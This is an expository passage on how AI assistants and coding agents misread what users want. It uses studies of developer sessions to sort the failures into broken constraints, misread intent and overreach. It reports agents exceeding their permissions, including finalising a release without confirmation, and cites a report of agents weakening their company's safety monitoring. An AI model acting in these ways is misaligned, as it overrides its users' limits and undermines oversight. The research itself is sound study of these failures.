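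Phone assistants also have trouble with requests that leave out details. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested seven leading agents on such requests. Some missing details could be found in the user's past activity, such as which restaurant "my usual restaurant" meant, but the agents struggled particularly with those they had to ask the user for. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that an assistant that doesn't ask falls back on its own assumptions, and reports that assistants can learn to ask through practice with users. Too many questions would be a nuisance, though, so an assistant also needs to recognize what users don't need to spell out.

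### Misreadings in real work

Programmers' records of their work with coding agents, which edit files and run commands, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find places where a developer had corrected or objected to what the agent did, which produced 16,118 episodes. When two experts checked 200 of these, they judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could belong to several categories, including these:

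| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a stated constraint | 38% | Asked for a minimal database change, it set up a full migration |
| The agent misread the developer's intent | 27% | It took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling, when the developer wanted separate pages |
| The agent did more than the developer had asked | 10% | It treated a question for discussion as permission to change the code |

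These categories correspond only roughly to the three failures. When a developer has stated a constraint, the agent has little to infer, so breaking it looks like a failure to act on a known wish. But the agent may also have lost track of the instruction, and it's usually impossible to tell from the conversation which happened. In 44% of the misread requests, the developer had left out something important, so a question from the agent might have prevented the mistake. Overreach is the closest match to acting on an intent the person didn't have, though 39% of overreach episodes also counted as misreadings.

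Most mistakes only waste the developer's time and reduce their trust. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

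Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Overreach made up a smaller share of episodes over time, while broken constraints made up a larger share. Agents seem to have improved more at technical work than at following developers' instructions, although the mix of tools and users also changed.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions. Users objected to or corrected the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%, while agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Yet a language model that rated the transcripts for success gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100. These findings are compatible, because a session may succeed after the user has spent an hour correcting misunderstandings. The study doesn't provide fully independent support for Tang and colleagues' work,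 because they took more than a quarter of their sessions from an earlier release of the same collection.

### What records of real use leave out

A misreading appears in these records only if the user objects to it. The records omit mistakes that developers quietly fix themselves and mistakes that users never notice. A user may also be satisfied with a pleasant answer to a question they didn't ask. Some objections may instead come from users who have changed their minds, as developers often do once they see what an agent has produced.

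Some sessions may also be missing entirely. The average success rating in *SWE-chat* was 73 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculated that it would fall to 51 if users had abandoned another 30% of all sessions without recording them and those sessions scored zero. The developers in both collections chose to publish their work with agents and may be more enthusiastic or skilled than most.

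Incidents that companies report are even harder to generalise from. They show that a failure can happen but not how often, because a company that searches more thoroughly will find more failures, and nobody publishes a matching count of the routine instructions that agents understood correctly. These records also can't show how much of an assistant's success or failure comes from text prediction, because every assistant in them has had further training.

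A better study would have users privately write down what they want, and what they would object to, before they start, then judge the result against that note. It would also need some users to work with a base model, given a prompt that makes an answer the natural continuation, so that researchers could compare it with the tuned version on the same requests.
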